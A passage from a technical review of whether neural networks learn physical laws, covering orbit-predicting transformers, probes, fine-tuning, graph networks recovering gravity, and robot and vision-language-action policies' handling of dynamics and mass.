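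The form of S is more informative. Fu and colleagues fitted S with a sum of kinetic and potential energy terms, and called a theory Hamiltonian if the two terms had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. When the data covered only the spring or the pendulum, over 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. Most switched to Lagrangian as the harder systems were added. For a double pendulum, a Lagrangian fit to the final layer had an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for a Hamiltonian fit.

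The switch probably reflects the data more than any general tendency of the networks. Hamilton's equations require momentum, but the networks received velocity, which is an adequate substitute only in the simpler systems. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result unsurprising and suggest letting networks learn their own coordinates. MASS also starts with a large advantage over an ordinary network, because its designers built in the assumption that the derivatives of a single function determine the motion.

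Ordinary transformers can differ in which layers do the computation, even when their training differs only in the random starting point. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tested networks trained on simple equations with an adjustable parameter, which produce each number in a sequence from the previous one. In each network, it replaced one layer's attention output with the output for a different parameter value. In two networks trained on the same equation, replacing the second layer's output moved the prediction at least 97% of the way to the prediction for the new value. In a third, it moved the prediction only 59% of the way.

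## Orbits: networks that predict planets and the search for Newton's law inside them

A planet alone with its star follows the same path whether we calculate it from Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force, so a network could predict such orbits perfectly after learning only about ellipses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicts orbits very well and concluded that it hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics. Others have since replied that the test itself destroyed the evidence, or that a few changes to training would have produced a different result.

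### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass, and the planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. They represented each system as a sequence of 1,000 observed positions, recorded either a week or six months apart. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

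A transformer with 109 million weights then learned to predict the next token in these 20 billion tokens of data. On systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is. When it continued an orbit for 100 steps from its own predictions, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

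The simulation left out the planets' small pulls on each other, so each orbit could be computed from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A Keplerian model therefore fits this data exactly, and a network could gain no accuracy by computing forces instead.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer (continued its training on a new task) and studied how it extrapolated from a few examples. They didn't search its activations for Newton's law. A few examples always fit many rules, so every learner has to favour some over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Somebody who knows Newtonian mechanics would try rules that depend on positions, velocities and masses, and a network that has learned those mechanics should do the same. Vafa has written that behaviour on new tasks separates Newton's laws from Kepler's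 predictions.

The probe is easiest to follow in a test case with few states and yes-or-no answers, such as a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at the left end and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" lead to the same state, the second position. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences labeled by their final positions. They do this for 100 sets of random labels, then compare the fine-tuned networks' predictions for pairs of new sequences.

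Write m(x) for the prediction for sequence x, and φ(x) for the state it leads to. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

the chance that two sequences get the same prediction if they lead to the same state. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

the chance that they get different predictions if they lead to different states. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes one state from another. Random labels for two positions agree half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of only 0.5. The published scores are therefore rescaled to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

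With five positions on the line, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although the next moves it predicted were always legal. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks keep only the information needed to predict the next token. The networks confused different Othello boards more often when the boards allowed the same moves. A transformer can still learn something useful from training even if it scores low on these measures. On Othello, an untrained transformer scored slightly higher than the trained one for respecting state (0.71) and much higher for distinguishing it (0.84), but the trained one was far better at learning to tell which colour had more discs, with 96% of its answers correct against 75%.

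For planets, the state is six numbers that describe the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses. The researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples, each with a different linear function of the state as the output, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They compared these copies with an oracle, a simple model given the true state. If the oracle's outputs for two inputs are close together across the datasets, the transformer's should be too. But the transformer often gave different outputs for nearly identical states, and it also gave similar outputs for very different ones.

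### Five formulas for one force

In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself on the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. The oracle, which this time based its prediction on the forces at the two labelled states most similar to the current one, did well.

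To find out what rule the transformer was following, the researchers fine-tuned it again to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, to its predictions. The program starts with simple formulas, changes and combines them at random, and keeps those that fit best. It accepts a longer formula only if the fit improves enough. The formulas could combine the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂, the distance r between them and constants, using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials.

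The search recovered Newton's F ∝ m₁m₂/r² from the oracle's predictions in all five samples of systems. It returned five different formulas when given the transformer's predictions. None resembled a physical law, and they included sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Taking this too literally would be a mistake, because all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network.

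A single network computes a single function. The search probably produced five unrelated formulas because no short formula fits that function, so it fitted the noise in each sample. For example, m₁ is never more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is always about 0.54, which makes the force effectively constant. The five formulas therefore aren't evidence of five separate rules, but the failure still counts against a Newtonian model, since the same search succeeded on the oracle's predictions.

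The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat uneven. The force varies by a factor of about two billion across the simulated systems, and training that minimises squared error gives hardly any weight to the weakest forces. The oracle avoids this problem because it looks up similar cases.

### Could an orbit reveal the planet's mass?

The oracle received the masses, but the transformer received only positions. The planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so an orbit's size and period can be used to calculate the star's mass but not the planet's. In this simulation, a planet as heavy as Jupiter at the Earth's distance from the Sun would move exactly as the Earth does, although the force on it would be 318 times as strong. No network could predict that force from the positions alone, even if it had learned Newton's law. The six-number state in the inductive bias probe has the same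 flaw, because it includes the planet's mass.

Vafa and colleagues partly avoided this problem. In the solar system test, they rescaled the forces so that the strongest force on each planet was 1, which cancels the planet's mass. In the larger test, they added two labelled points from every test system to the training data and tested only points whose states resembled those in training. One labelled point is enough in principle, because if the force is F₁ at distance r₁, it is F₁(r₁/r)² at any other distance r by Newton's law. For example, a force of 8 units at 1 AU falls to 2 units at 2 AU.

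However, these hints were only in the training data, not in the input. To use them, the transformer had to store a constant for each of 1,000 test systems in its weights and retrieve the right one when given another part of the same orbit. It may therefore have failed partly because it did not store or retrieve these constants correctly. A fairer oracle would have received the positions, the velocities and the same two hints, but no masses.

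A variant with two bodies of similar mass answers the objection better, because the orbits determine both masses. Both bodies circle their common centre of mass, and the lighter one is farther from it. Suppose they are 1 AU apart, one is three times as far from the centre as the other, and each orbit takes 11.2 years. The separation and the period give a total of 0.008 solar masses, and the ratio of the distances divides this into 0.002 and 0.006. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million such pairs and gave it two labelled points in every sequence, and it still extrapolated poorly. Symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least grows with mass and shrinks with distance.

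The missing masses therefore weaken the evidence from the five formulas, but they don't explain the main result, which is that these transformers don't extrapolate according to Newtonian mechanics when they learn a new task from a few examples.

### Does fine-tuning erase the physics?

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) is one of several later papers that discuss this result.

*From Observation to Insight* calls this result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation, and describes it as a finding about what the networks have internalised. But the inductive bias probe measures how a network learns, and a network could contain information about forces without using it to learn something new.

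*The Observer Effect in World Models* argues that this is what happened. It repeats the orbit experiment and compares the transformer before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on the frozen network predicted forces in unfamiliar systems, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After all the weights were fine-tuned, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Fine-tuning just the last layer gave 0.65.

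The paper also reports that fine-tuning barely altered the early layers but made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the deeper ones, while mass stayed as readable as before. It attributes this to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1. That criticism applies to the solar system test, which has only one star, but not to the larger test, for which Vafa and colleagues say they drew the stars' masses from the same range as in the original training.

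The frozen network also represented forces incompletely. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/r² plus an extra term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. This only partly matches Newton's law, in which the star's mass multiplies 1/r². For the real planets, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its predicted forces for Uranus were off by about 70%.

Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. Vafa and colleagues set out to test whether the network is a good starting point for new problems in mechanics. If a little fine-tuning wipes out the information about forces, it is a poor one, but in that case their test can't show that the information was absent before fine-tuning. The probe on the frozen network also can't show whether the network used the information, because the energy of a pendulum was readable in a network whose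 predictions didn't depend on it.

### Coarse positions and long memories

Liu and colleagues looked to the training for the cause of the failure. The transformer from which they could read position with an R² of only 0.86 was the one Vafa and colleagues had released. It starts training with an unrelated list of random numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so it has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used the probe to draw a circular orbit as the transformer encodes it, the circle came out as four fuzzy clouds.

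Smaller bins make the problem worse. In small transformers trained on sine waves, the shortfall 1 − R² scaled roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. With twice as many bins, a model therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker, because a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without knowing the distance. This seems too strong, because the probe examined only the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. The transformer's forecasts were so accurate that it must locate planets much more precisely in later layers.

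The rounding may be a bigger obstacle. Each bin is 0.0143 AU wide. At the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, gravity moves a planet's next weekly position 0.0145 AU, or about one bin, away from the straight line through its last two positions. At Jupiter's distance, the shift is less than a twentieth of a bin, so a transformer that used only the last two rounded positions couldn't detect gravity there. For the weekly data, the transformer has to combine many past positions, as a Keplerian model does.

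Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. At first this made long forecasts much worse, because small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tried.

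Even with these changes, whether the network learned a Newtonian model depended on how many past positions it received as input. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues therefore call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian, and they found a gradual transition between them as the number of positions changed.

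The Keplerian network was better at long-range prediction. This makes sense if the positions are noisy, because a fit to 100 points averages out much of the noise. The best noise level in training was 0.1. With that much noise in each position, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.2 time units apart would typically be off by about 0.7 along each axis, which is large compared with the speed of 1 for a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 in these simulations. Somebody who judged the networks only by their forecasts would choose the Keplerian one, even though the force is easier to read from the other.

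Limiting the network to two positions also builds in a substantial part of Newtonian mechanics. Two positions stand in for a position and a velocity, so the limit builds in the assumption that these are enough to determine what happens next. It does not specify the form of the force.

### What a readable force adds to a good prediction

Part of the force result follows from accurate prediction alone. Let rₙ be the planet's present position, rₙ₋₁ the one before and rₙ₊₁ the next, with a time Δt between them. For short steps,

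rₙ₊₁ ≈ rₙ + vΔt + ½aΔt²

rₙ₋₁ ≈ rₙ − vΔt + ½aΔt²,

where v is the velocity and a the acceleration. Adding the two lines removes the velocity, and rearranging gives

a ≈ (rₙ₊₁ − 2rₙ + rₙ₋₁)/Δt².

The acceleration is therefore approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions. A network that receives two of them and predicts the third may well hold all three in one layer, and a linear probe can then read the acceleration by weighting them in the ratio 1:−2:1. The force on a planet of fixed mass is proportional to its acceleration, so a linear probe can read the force too. Even a lookup table that returned the right next position would pass this test if the probe could see its input and output.

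For the orbits that Liu and colleagues simulated, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a weighted sum of three positions often approximates the acceleration very well. On a circular orbit at distance 1, it gives 0.997 instead of 1. But it fails on the tightest and most elongated orbits in their data. When such a planet passes its star at a distance of 0.1, the true acceleration is 100 and the weighted sum gives only 19. R² depends heavily on extreme values like these, so an R² of 0.999 probably requires more than the weighted sum.

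However, the force can also be computed easily from the input. GM was always 1, so the force depended only on the planet's present position, which the network received. A layer that computes enough different functions of the two coordinates may let a linear probe approximate 1/r², even if the network has learned nothing about motion. Running the probe on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from this. The network with 100 past positions partly serves as that control. It also received the present position, but the force was less readable from it, so the shorter memory did change what the network computes.

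It is less clear that the two networks work by different methods. If GM is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its whole ellipse, and the ellipse and the present position determine the force. Each network therefore had enough information to compute both the ellipse and the force, and the probes show which was easier to read from it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on linear probes. To show that the second network uses the force to make its predictions, they would have to change its internal representation of the force and check that the predicted next position changes accordingly.

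The weighted sum also affects how to interpret the correlation of 0.91 in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. A probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, which suggests that the transformer computed much of what the probe found. For its fluid experiments, the paper describes this control as a regression on the input at a single moment. If the orbit control was similar, a probe given several successive positions would have been a stronger baseline.

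### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered the law of gravitation from a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link between points. They trained the network on 30 years of NASA data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all.

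For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes the displacement between them and returns a vector that plays the role of a force. The design requires the forces on the two bodies to be equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. The model then adds up the forces on each body and divides the sum by a number specific to that body, which is Newton's second law with the number as the mass. Training determined both the masses and the force function, and the design did not specify how force depends on mass or distance.

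The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, but its simulated orbits began to drift from the real ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the force function alone. Newton's law of gravitation scored highest among the over a hundred million formulas they tested. When they replaced the neural force function with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the simulated orbits were as accurate as those from Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

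These masses can be worked out because real planets and moons pull on each other. For example, we can calculate Jupiter's mass from how its moons move. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and the network estimated their masses less accurately. Lemos and colleagues explain that if a body's pull on others is negligible, its mass is "unidentifiable" from the motions. Every planet in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues has a negligible pull on others, so its mass can't be identified this way.

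This is stronger evidence of a law inside a network than a linear probe provides, because Lemos and colleagues replaced the part of the network that calculates forces with Newton's formula and got better predictions. But they knew which part to replace only because they had built the network to have it. They say their success also depended on the laws of motion they built in and on helpful choices such as spherical coordinates and logarithmic units. Their result shows that orbits contain enough information to recover the law of gravitation, given the rest of Newtonian mechanics, but not that an ordinary transformer would find the law unaided.

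### Where Kepler and Newton part

The two models make different predictions when a third body is involved. When Jupiter and Saturn are closest, Jupiter pulls on Saturn with about half a percent of the Sun's force, so Saturn's path departs slightly from any fixed ellipse. A Newtonian model predicts this departure by adding Jupiter's pull to the Sun's, while a Keplerian model can only fit a new ellipse afterwards. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune by working backwards from such departures in the orbit of Uranus.

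The network that Liu and colleagues call Newtonian would also fail to account for Jupiter's pull. It learned a map of a single gravitational field, which gives a planet's acceleration at each position around one star of fixed mass. Only the graph network learned something that deserves to be called the law of gravitation, because its rule gives the force between any two bodies and so lets it add up the pulls of several.

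Orbital elements, the numbers that describe a planet's Keplerian ellipse, remain useful even where planets disturb each other. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) extracts these elements from a short Newtonian simulation of a planetary system. It then trains a network designed to be easy to interpret and turns it into equations, which work better than the original network on cases beyond the training data.

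A test with only one planet would distinguish the models without fine-tuning or a probe. Suppose a collision changes the planet's velocity and puts it on a new orbit around the same star. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions can predict correctly again as soon as it has two positions from the new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix positions from both orbits until the old ones were no longer among the last 100.

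Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) propose a more general test in *LAWFUL*. They distinguish between predicting accurately, containing a readable law, and using that law everywhere it holds. They say that no published method of studying a network's internals, including those Vafa and Liu used on orbits, had tested the third. They test a transformer that predicts a radar signal from recordings of a person's movements. Under the Doppler law, the signal's frequency shifts by 2v/λ, where v is the person's speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength.

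Chen and colleagues scaled this speed up or down in the recordings, over the range the radar can measure, and checked whether the predicted frequency changed in proportion. They then copied activations from the altered runs into the original ones to find which parts of the network were responsible. Half of the network's components accounted for 91% of its agreement with the law.

For orbits, the corresponding test would place a planet at different distances from its star and compare how much its predicted path bends. At six-month intervals around a star like the Sun, this bending should shift the planet's next position by about 26 bins at Jupiter's distance and about 6 bins at twice that distance. This test could be run on the transformer of Vafa and colleagues without fine-tuning, which might erase what the model has learned.

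## Robots and game-playing agents trained by success alone

A network that predicts orbits must contain some rule for finding the planet's next position, because that is what it outputs. A robot that learns to hit targets outputs only actions, and its training doesn't reward it for predicting what will happen next.

### A robot that throws

The real machine closest to the launcher is TossingBot, a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin and throws them into boxes beyond its reach. In *TossingBot*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019) fixed the angle of every throw at 45° above the horizontal, so only the release speed could vary. If the object lands at the same height it was released from, the range formula gives v = √(gR), so a 1-metre throw needs a speed of 3.1 metres per second and a 1.5-metre throw needs 3.8 metres per second.

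The formula ignores air resistance and treats the object as a point. But a ping-pong ball slows down in the air, and a screwdriver held by its shaft can swing forward and leave the gripper faster than the gripper is moving. TossingBot therefore has a neural network that takes an image of the bin and adds a correction to the formula's speed. The robot learned the correction over 15,000 attempts. After each throw, including misses, a camera recorded where the object had landed, and the robot trained on the difference between the speed it had used and the speed the formula gives for that place.

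Zeng and colleagues compared this design with one that used only the formula and one that learned the whole speed, after initial training on the formula's answers. These are the percentages of throws that landed in the right box, for objects used in training:

| Version | Simulation, trained boxes | Simulation, new boxes | Real robot, trained boxes | Real robot, new boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 56.2 | 26.5 | 54.2 | 32.7 |
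| Formula alone | 82.6 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Formula plus learned correction | 88.6 | 87.2 | 84.7 | 83.9 |

In the simulation, which has no air resistance, the formula alone did almost as well as the full system. On the real robot, the correction raised accuracy by over 20 percentage points. It helped about as much with unfamiliar objects, raising accuracy from 58.5% to 82.3%, slightly better than untrained people did with the same objects.

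When the researchers moved the boxes, the accuracy of the two versions with the formula hardly changed, while the version without it lost much of its accuracy. Yet the relation between distance and speed is a very gentle curve. A ball thrown at the average of the correct speeds for 1 metre and 1.5 metres would land less than 2 centimetres short of a target at 1.25 metres. The network's hits on the boxes it was trained on were therefore poor evidence that it had learned even this curve, let alone anything about gravity.

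The successful version contains an explicit model of gravity, because its designers wrote 9.8 m/s² into the formula. The network accounted only for the effects of an object's shape and grip. Its internal features for one ping-pong ball closely matched those for other ping-pong balls, but not those for a wooden block of similar colour. This shows that the network represents an object's kind, which is part of the state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the features may also reflect physical properties that affect flight, but they didn't test for any.

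### What changes when gravity varies

TossingBot always threw under the same gravity, so one constant was enough. If gravity instead varied between episodes from 6 to 14 m/s², and the launcher didn't receive its value, no fixed table or curve could hit the target in every episode. At a launch speed of 10 m/s, a target 5 metres away needs an angle of 14.7° under Earth's gravity, but the same throw travels 8.2 metres when gravity is 6 m/s² and 3.5 metres when it is 14 m/s².

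The first throw has to be a guess, but where the ball lands reveals the strength of gravity. If it lands at 3.5 metres, then g = v² sin(2θ)/R = 14, and the next angle should be 22.2°. To find that angle, the launcher has to carry some information from one throw to the next, though this needn't be g. It could store the first angle and where the ball landed, then multiply sin(2θ) by 5/3.5, which also gives 22.2°. An observer could still work out g from the stored information, as the theorems about memory would lead us to expect. More generally, Zhu points out that an agent's history can help it identify the dynamics even when it observes the full physical state.

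Training on varied physics doesn't always force a policy to estimate that physics. A robot that continuously corrects its movements may cope with a wide range of gravities without estimating any of them, as the steering projectile does. Researchers therefore have to check whether each robot estimates gravity.

### The memory of a robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy for a human-like robot hand in simulations where the physics varied between episodes. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The policy received none of these values. It was a recurrent network, so it carried a set of numbers from each time step to the next as a memory.

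The researchers trained a small neural network as a probe to predict, from this memory alone, whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. They tested gravity, the cube's size and mass, and the length of the simulation's time step. At the start of an episode, the probe did little better than guessing. Within a few seconds, its accuracy passed 80% for some parameters, including size, but was only 50–60% for mass. A related policy, which turned a block over by tossing it, stored more information about mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest this is because mass matters more when tossing.

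A finer probe divided the possible cube sizes into eight equal bands. Its uncertainty about the size fell from 3 bits to about 2, which is like narrowing eight equally likely bands to four. The researchers infer that the policy stores only what it needs to act well. But a probe sets only a lower limit on what is stored, since a better one might recover more. Size was also easier to read from policies trained on more varied physics (83% accuracy against 68%), although those policies had generally trained for longer too.

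Other tests examined whether the policy uses its memory. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the hand took about 1.6 seconds longer for its first flip of the cube than for later ones, which took about 4 seconds. Erasing the memory after the tenth flip slowed the hand down again, although the physics stayed the same, so the policy relies on its memory. When the researchers instead changed the physics and left the memory intact, the hand failed more often than after an erasure. They suggest that the policy kept choosing actions suited to the old physics. Some of these failures may have occurred because the new physics was harder, since trials that reach ten flips probably have easier physics than average and a new random setting will tend to be harder.

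The hand is therefore evidence that a policy can infer parameters of the dynamics and that it uses its memory. But nobody tested whether changing only the part of the memory that encodes, for example, gravity would make the hand move as if gravity had changed. A policy can also store a parameter without having a rule for predicting where the cube will go.

### Eight numbers for a walking robot

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave a four-legged robot's controller a separate representation of physical conditions. In simulation, one network compressed 17 properties of the robot and the ground, such as friction, load and motor strength, into a code of eight numbers. A second network, the policy, received this code and the robot's current state, and the two networks learned together to walk. A real robot has no access to the 17 properties, so the researchers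 trained a third network to estimate the code from the last half second of states and actions. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on ice and on sand, or with a heavy load.

In simulated tests under changing conditions, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with the estimated code and 76.2% with the true code. A policy trained to cope with varied conditions without any code succeeded 62.4% of the time, and a version that estimated the 17 facts instead of the code succeeded 56.5% of the time. One reason may be that different combinations of facts can have the same effect on the robot's movements, just as different combinations of launch speed and gravity can send a ball the same distance, so the policy doesn't need the separate values to choose the right action.

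When the real robot, with plastic on its feet, stepped onto an oily sheet, two of the eight numbers changed as it slipped and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. It crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. In simulation, success fell to 52.1% when the researchers turned off the estimates, which shows that the policy uses them.

The code holds information about the dynamics, but only as an adjustment to how the robot should walk. Kumar and colleagues say that it doesn't have to match any true physical quantity. The code also didn't come from training on success alone, since they designed its place in the system and supplied the 17 facts during training.

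### Agents that see only some of the time

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, made prediction useful to an agent by withholding some of its observations. At each step, the agent received a real observation with a fixed probability. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, which took as input the previous observation, real or generated, and the agent's last action. Training adjusted both networks only to raise the agent's score and never compared the second network's output with the real observation it replaced.

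In one task, the agent moved a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Agents could still do this when they saw only one frame in ten, and about half the time when they saw one in twenty. To test whether the second network had learned to predict, the researchers trained new agents using only its predictions and then moved them to the original task. The most successful ones swung the pole up and balanced it briefly. This is strong evidence that the network had learned the task's dynamics. It is also evidence that the original agent used those dynamics, since it acted on the same predictions. When agents could see most of the frames, no useful predictor developed.

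The predictors made some consistent errors:

- In one of them, the pole balanced at a tilt instead of upright.
- In a grid world, a typical network predicted how the view would shift when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved up or left.
- In a car-racing game, the network tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view, and it sometimes predicted a turn that wasn't there.

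None of these errors stopped the agents from doing their tasks. A simplified version of the balancing problem shows why a wrong model can be good enough. A pole of length l, with its weight at the top, falls away from the vertical with an angular acceleration of (g/l)θ, where θ is its tilt in radians. Suppose a controller pushes back with kθ + cω, where ω is the rate at which the tilt changes. The result is

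angular acceleration = −(k − g/l)θ − cω,

and the pole returns to upright whenever k is greater than g/l and c is positive. For a one-metre pole on Earth, g/l is 9.8. Someone who believed it was 20 might choose k = 30, and the pole would still balance. Freeman and colleagues say that for this task a model can be "almost arbitrarily wrong".

What the second network learned also depended on its design. In the grid world, a network that treated every part of the view alike learned to predict some of the shifts. A more flexible network did almost as well at the task, but its outputs had no recognisable relation to the next view. The agent had probably learned to use them as a kind of memory.

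An agent can also contain dynamics without having a separate network for them. Many game-playing agents learn values, which are estimates of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. In a world without chance, correct values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards and the maximum is over the next action a′. If you know the values for several goals, you can look for the next state that satisfies all the equations at once.

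*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted a model in this way from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to four goals. The agent's values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Presumably training had made the values consistent with one another across real movements long before they were accurate. Richens and colleagues needed many more goals because they used only an agent's choices. The extracted model is evidence that the agent had learned the arm's dynamics, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to choose its actions.

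### Robots that follow written instructions

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. One of the most studied, OpenVLA, has 7 billion weights and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). These models mostly learn by copying demonstrations, so success affects their training only through the choice of which demonstrations to copy.

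*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) tested whether OpenVLA represents the current state of a scene, by probing all 33 of its hidden layers for the relations between objects and the action in progress. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tried to test for dynamics instead. They represented each camera image by the average of the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter its first layer. They then trained a linear probe on a later layer to predict how this average would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps.

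The best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step, depending on the set of tasks, and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps. They consistently outperformed probes on the embeddings. An early version of OpenVLA showed much less sign of the effect. Molinari and colleagues conclude that the model has an implicit world model.

This conclusion is too strong. Robots doing the same task tend to go through the same stages, so a probe could identify the task and stage from the activations and learn for itself what usually comes next. The increase in accuracy with longer intervals fits this explanation, although Molinari and colleagues attribute it to noise in the short-term changes. A model of the dynamics would also have to give different predictions for different actions in the same scene, but the data for these probes included only the actions that the robot took. The result is good evidence that the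 activations encode the state of the scene, but only weak evidence that they encode its dynamics. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the researchers didn't intervene on the activations.

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) added activity associated with concepts such as "fast", "slow" and "up" to OpenVLA's layers, which changed how a simulated robot moved. It also steered a different model on a real robot arm. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reads features with a linear formula and makes small changes along the same directions, which smoothly alter the output. Both papers give evidence that the models use these features, but the features describe the robot's own movement, and a model could have them without representing how objects respond to forces.

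### Making the carton heavier

Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested directly for information about mass. A linear probe on the activations for an object's name identified the heavier of two objects about 69% of the time on average across seven models (chance is 50%). Mass was among the hardest of the twelve properties to read. The score may still overstate what the models represent, because the labels came from a language model that estimated typical weights from the objects' names. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the objects, such as a mug and a towel, even if the activations did not encode mass itself.

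Xu then made objects heavier in simulation without changing their shape. A milk carton went from 32 grams to 309, and the instruction now referred to a "full carton of milk". In other tests, coffee or soup was visible in an open container. Xu compared the first ten movement commands after the robot grasped the object with those from the original tests. In three of the six models, the two sets differed by about as much as repeated runs of the original tests differed from each other.

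The other three models changed their movements, but the changes did not follow mass. SmolVLA lifted the carton more slowly when the instruction said "full", but also when it said "empty". The other two lifted visibly full containers faster, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly. This is evidence that the models represent state weakly, and it gives no sign that they use it.

They had little reason to learn to use it, because the simulator they practised in gives every object the same density, so a full container had never weighed more than an empty one. Looking at only the first ten commands could also miss a reaction that came later, once the arm began to lag behind its commands.

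*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a similar gap for a simpler fact, the identity of the object named in the instruction. An input can also strongly affect a model's actions while barely changing its representations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found this for words for directions in one model, GR00T N1.7.

Even a clear representation of state may come straight from the input. *CaPtain* (2026) probed a robot agent for whether it was holding an object and for distances in the scene. The probes did equally well with every image hidden, because the agent got the state mainly from numbers in its text input.

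### Changes that no camera can show

A stiff door may look the same as a loose one until a robot tries to open it. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a policy adapts an internal code as it tries to open a door and observes the result. Nobody trained the code to match the door's hidden physical parameter, but it accurately predicts that parameter by the time the robot succeeds. The researchers also transferred a code from one door to another with the same physics but a different shape. This is better evidence than a probe on familiar scenes because it separates the door's physics from its appearance. The policy therefore infers a parameter of the dynamics, and the transfer suggests that the policy also uses it.

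Other developers train their robots to predict as well as act, so a predictor inside them is expected. *ForceLDM* (2026) recovered upcoming movements and contact forces from one such policy as it inserted a USB plug. This is evidence that the policy models dynamics, though some of the predicted movement is just the robot's own plan. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a model that generates a video of what it expects along with each batch of actions. In varied scenes, episodes where the early video was accurate succeeded twice as often as those where it was poor. This correlation doesn't show that better prediction causes success, since an unusual scene could make both worse.

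A policy with a built-in predictor can still have the wrong dynamics. *RoboAda* (2026) altered a robot so that it carried out only half of each commanded movement. The policy's weights were fixed, and it kept predicting the full movement. An added module compared commands with results, identified the change within four to six batches of actions and restored most of the lost movement.

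## Video models: falling objects on screen and physics in the activations

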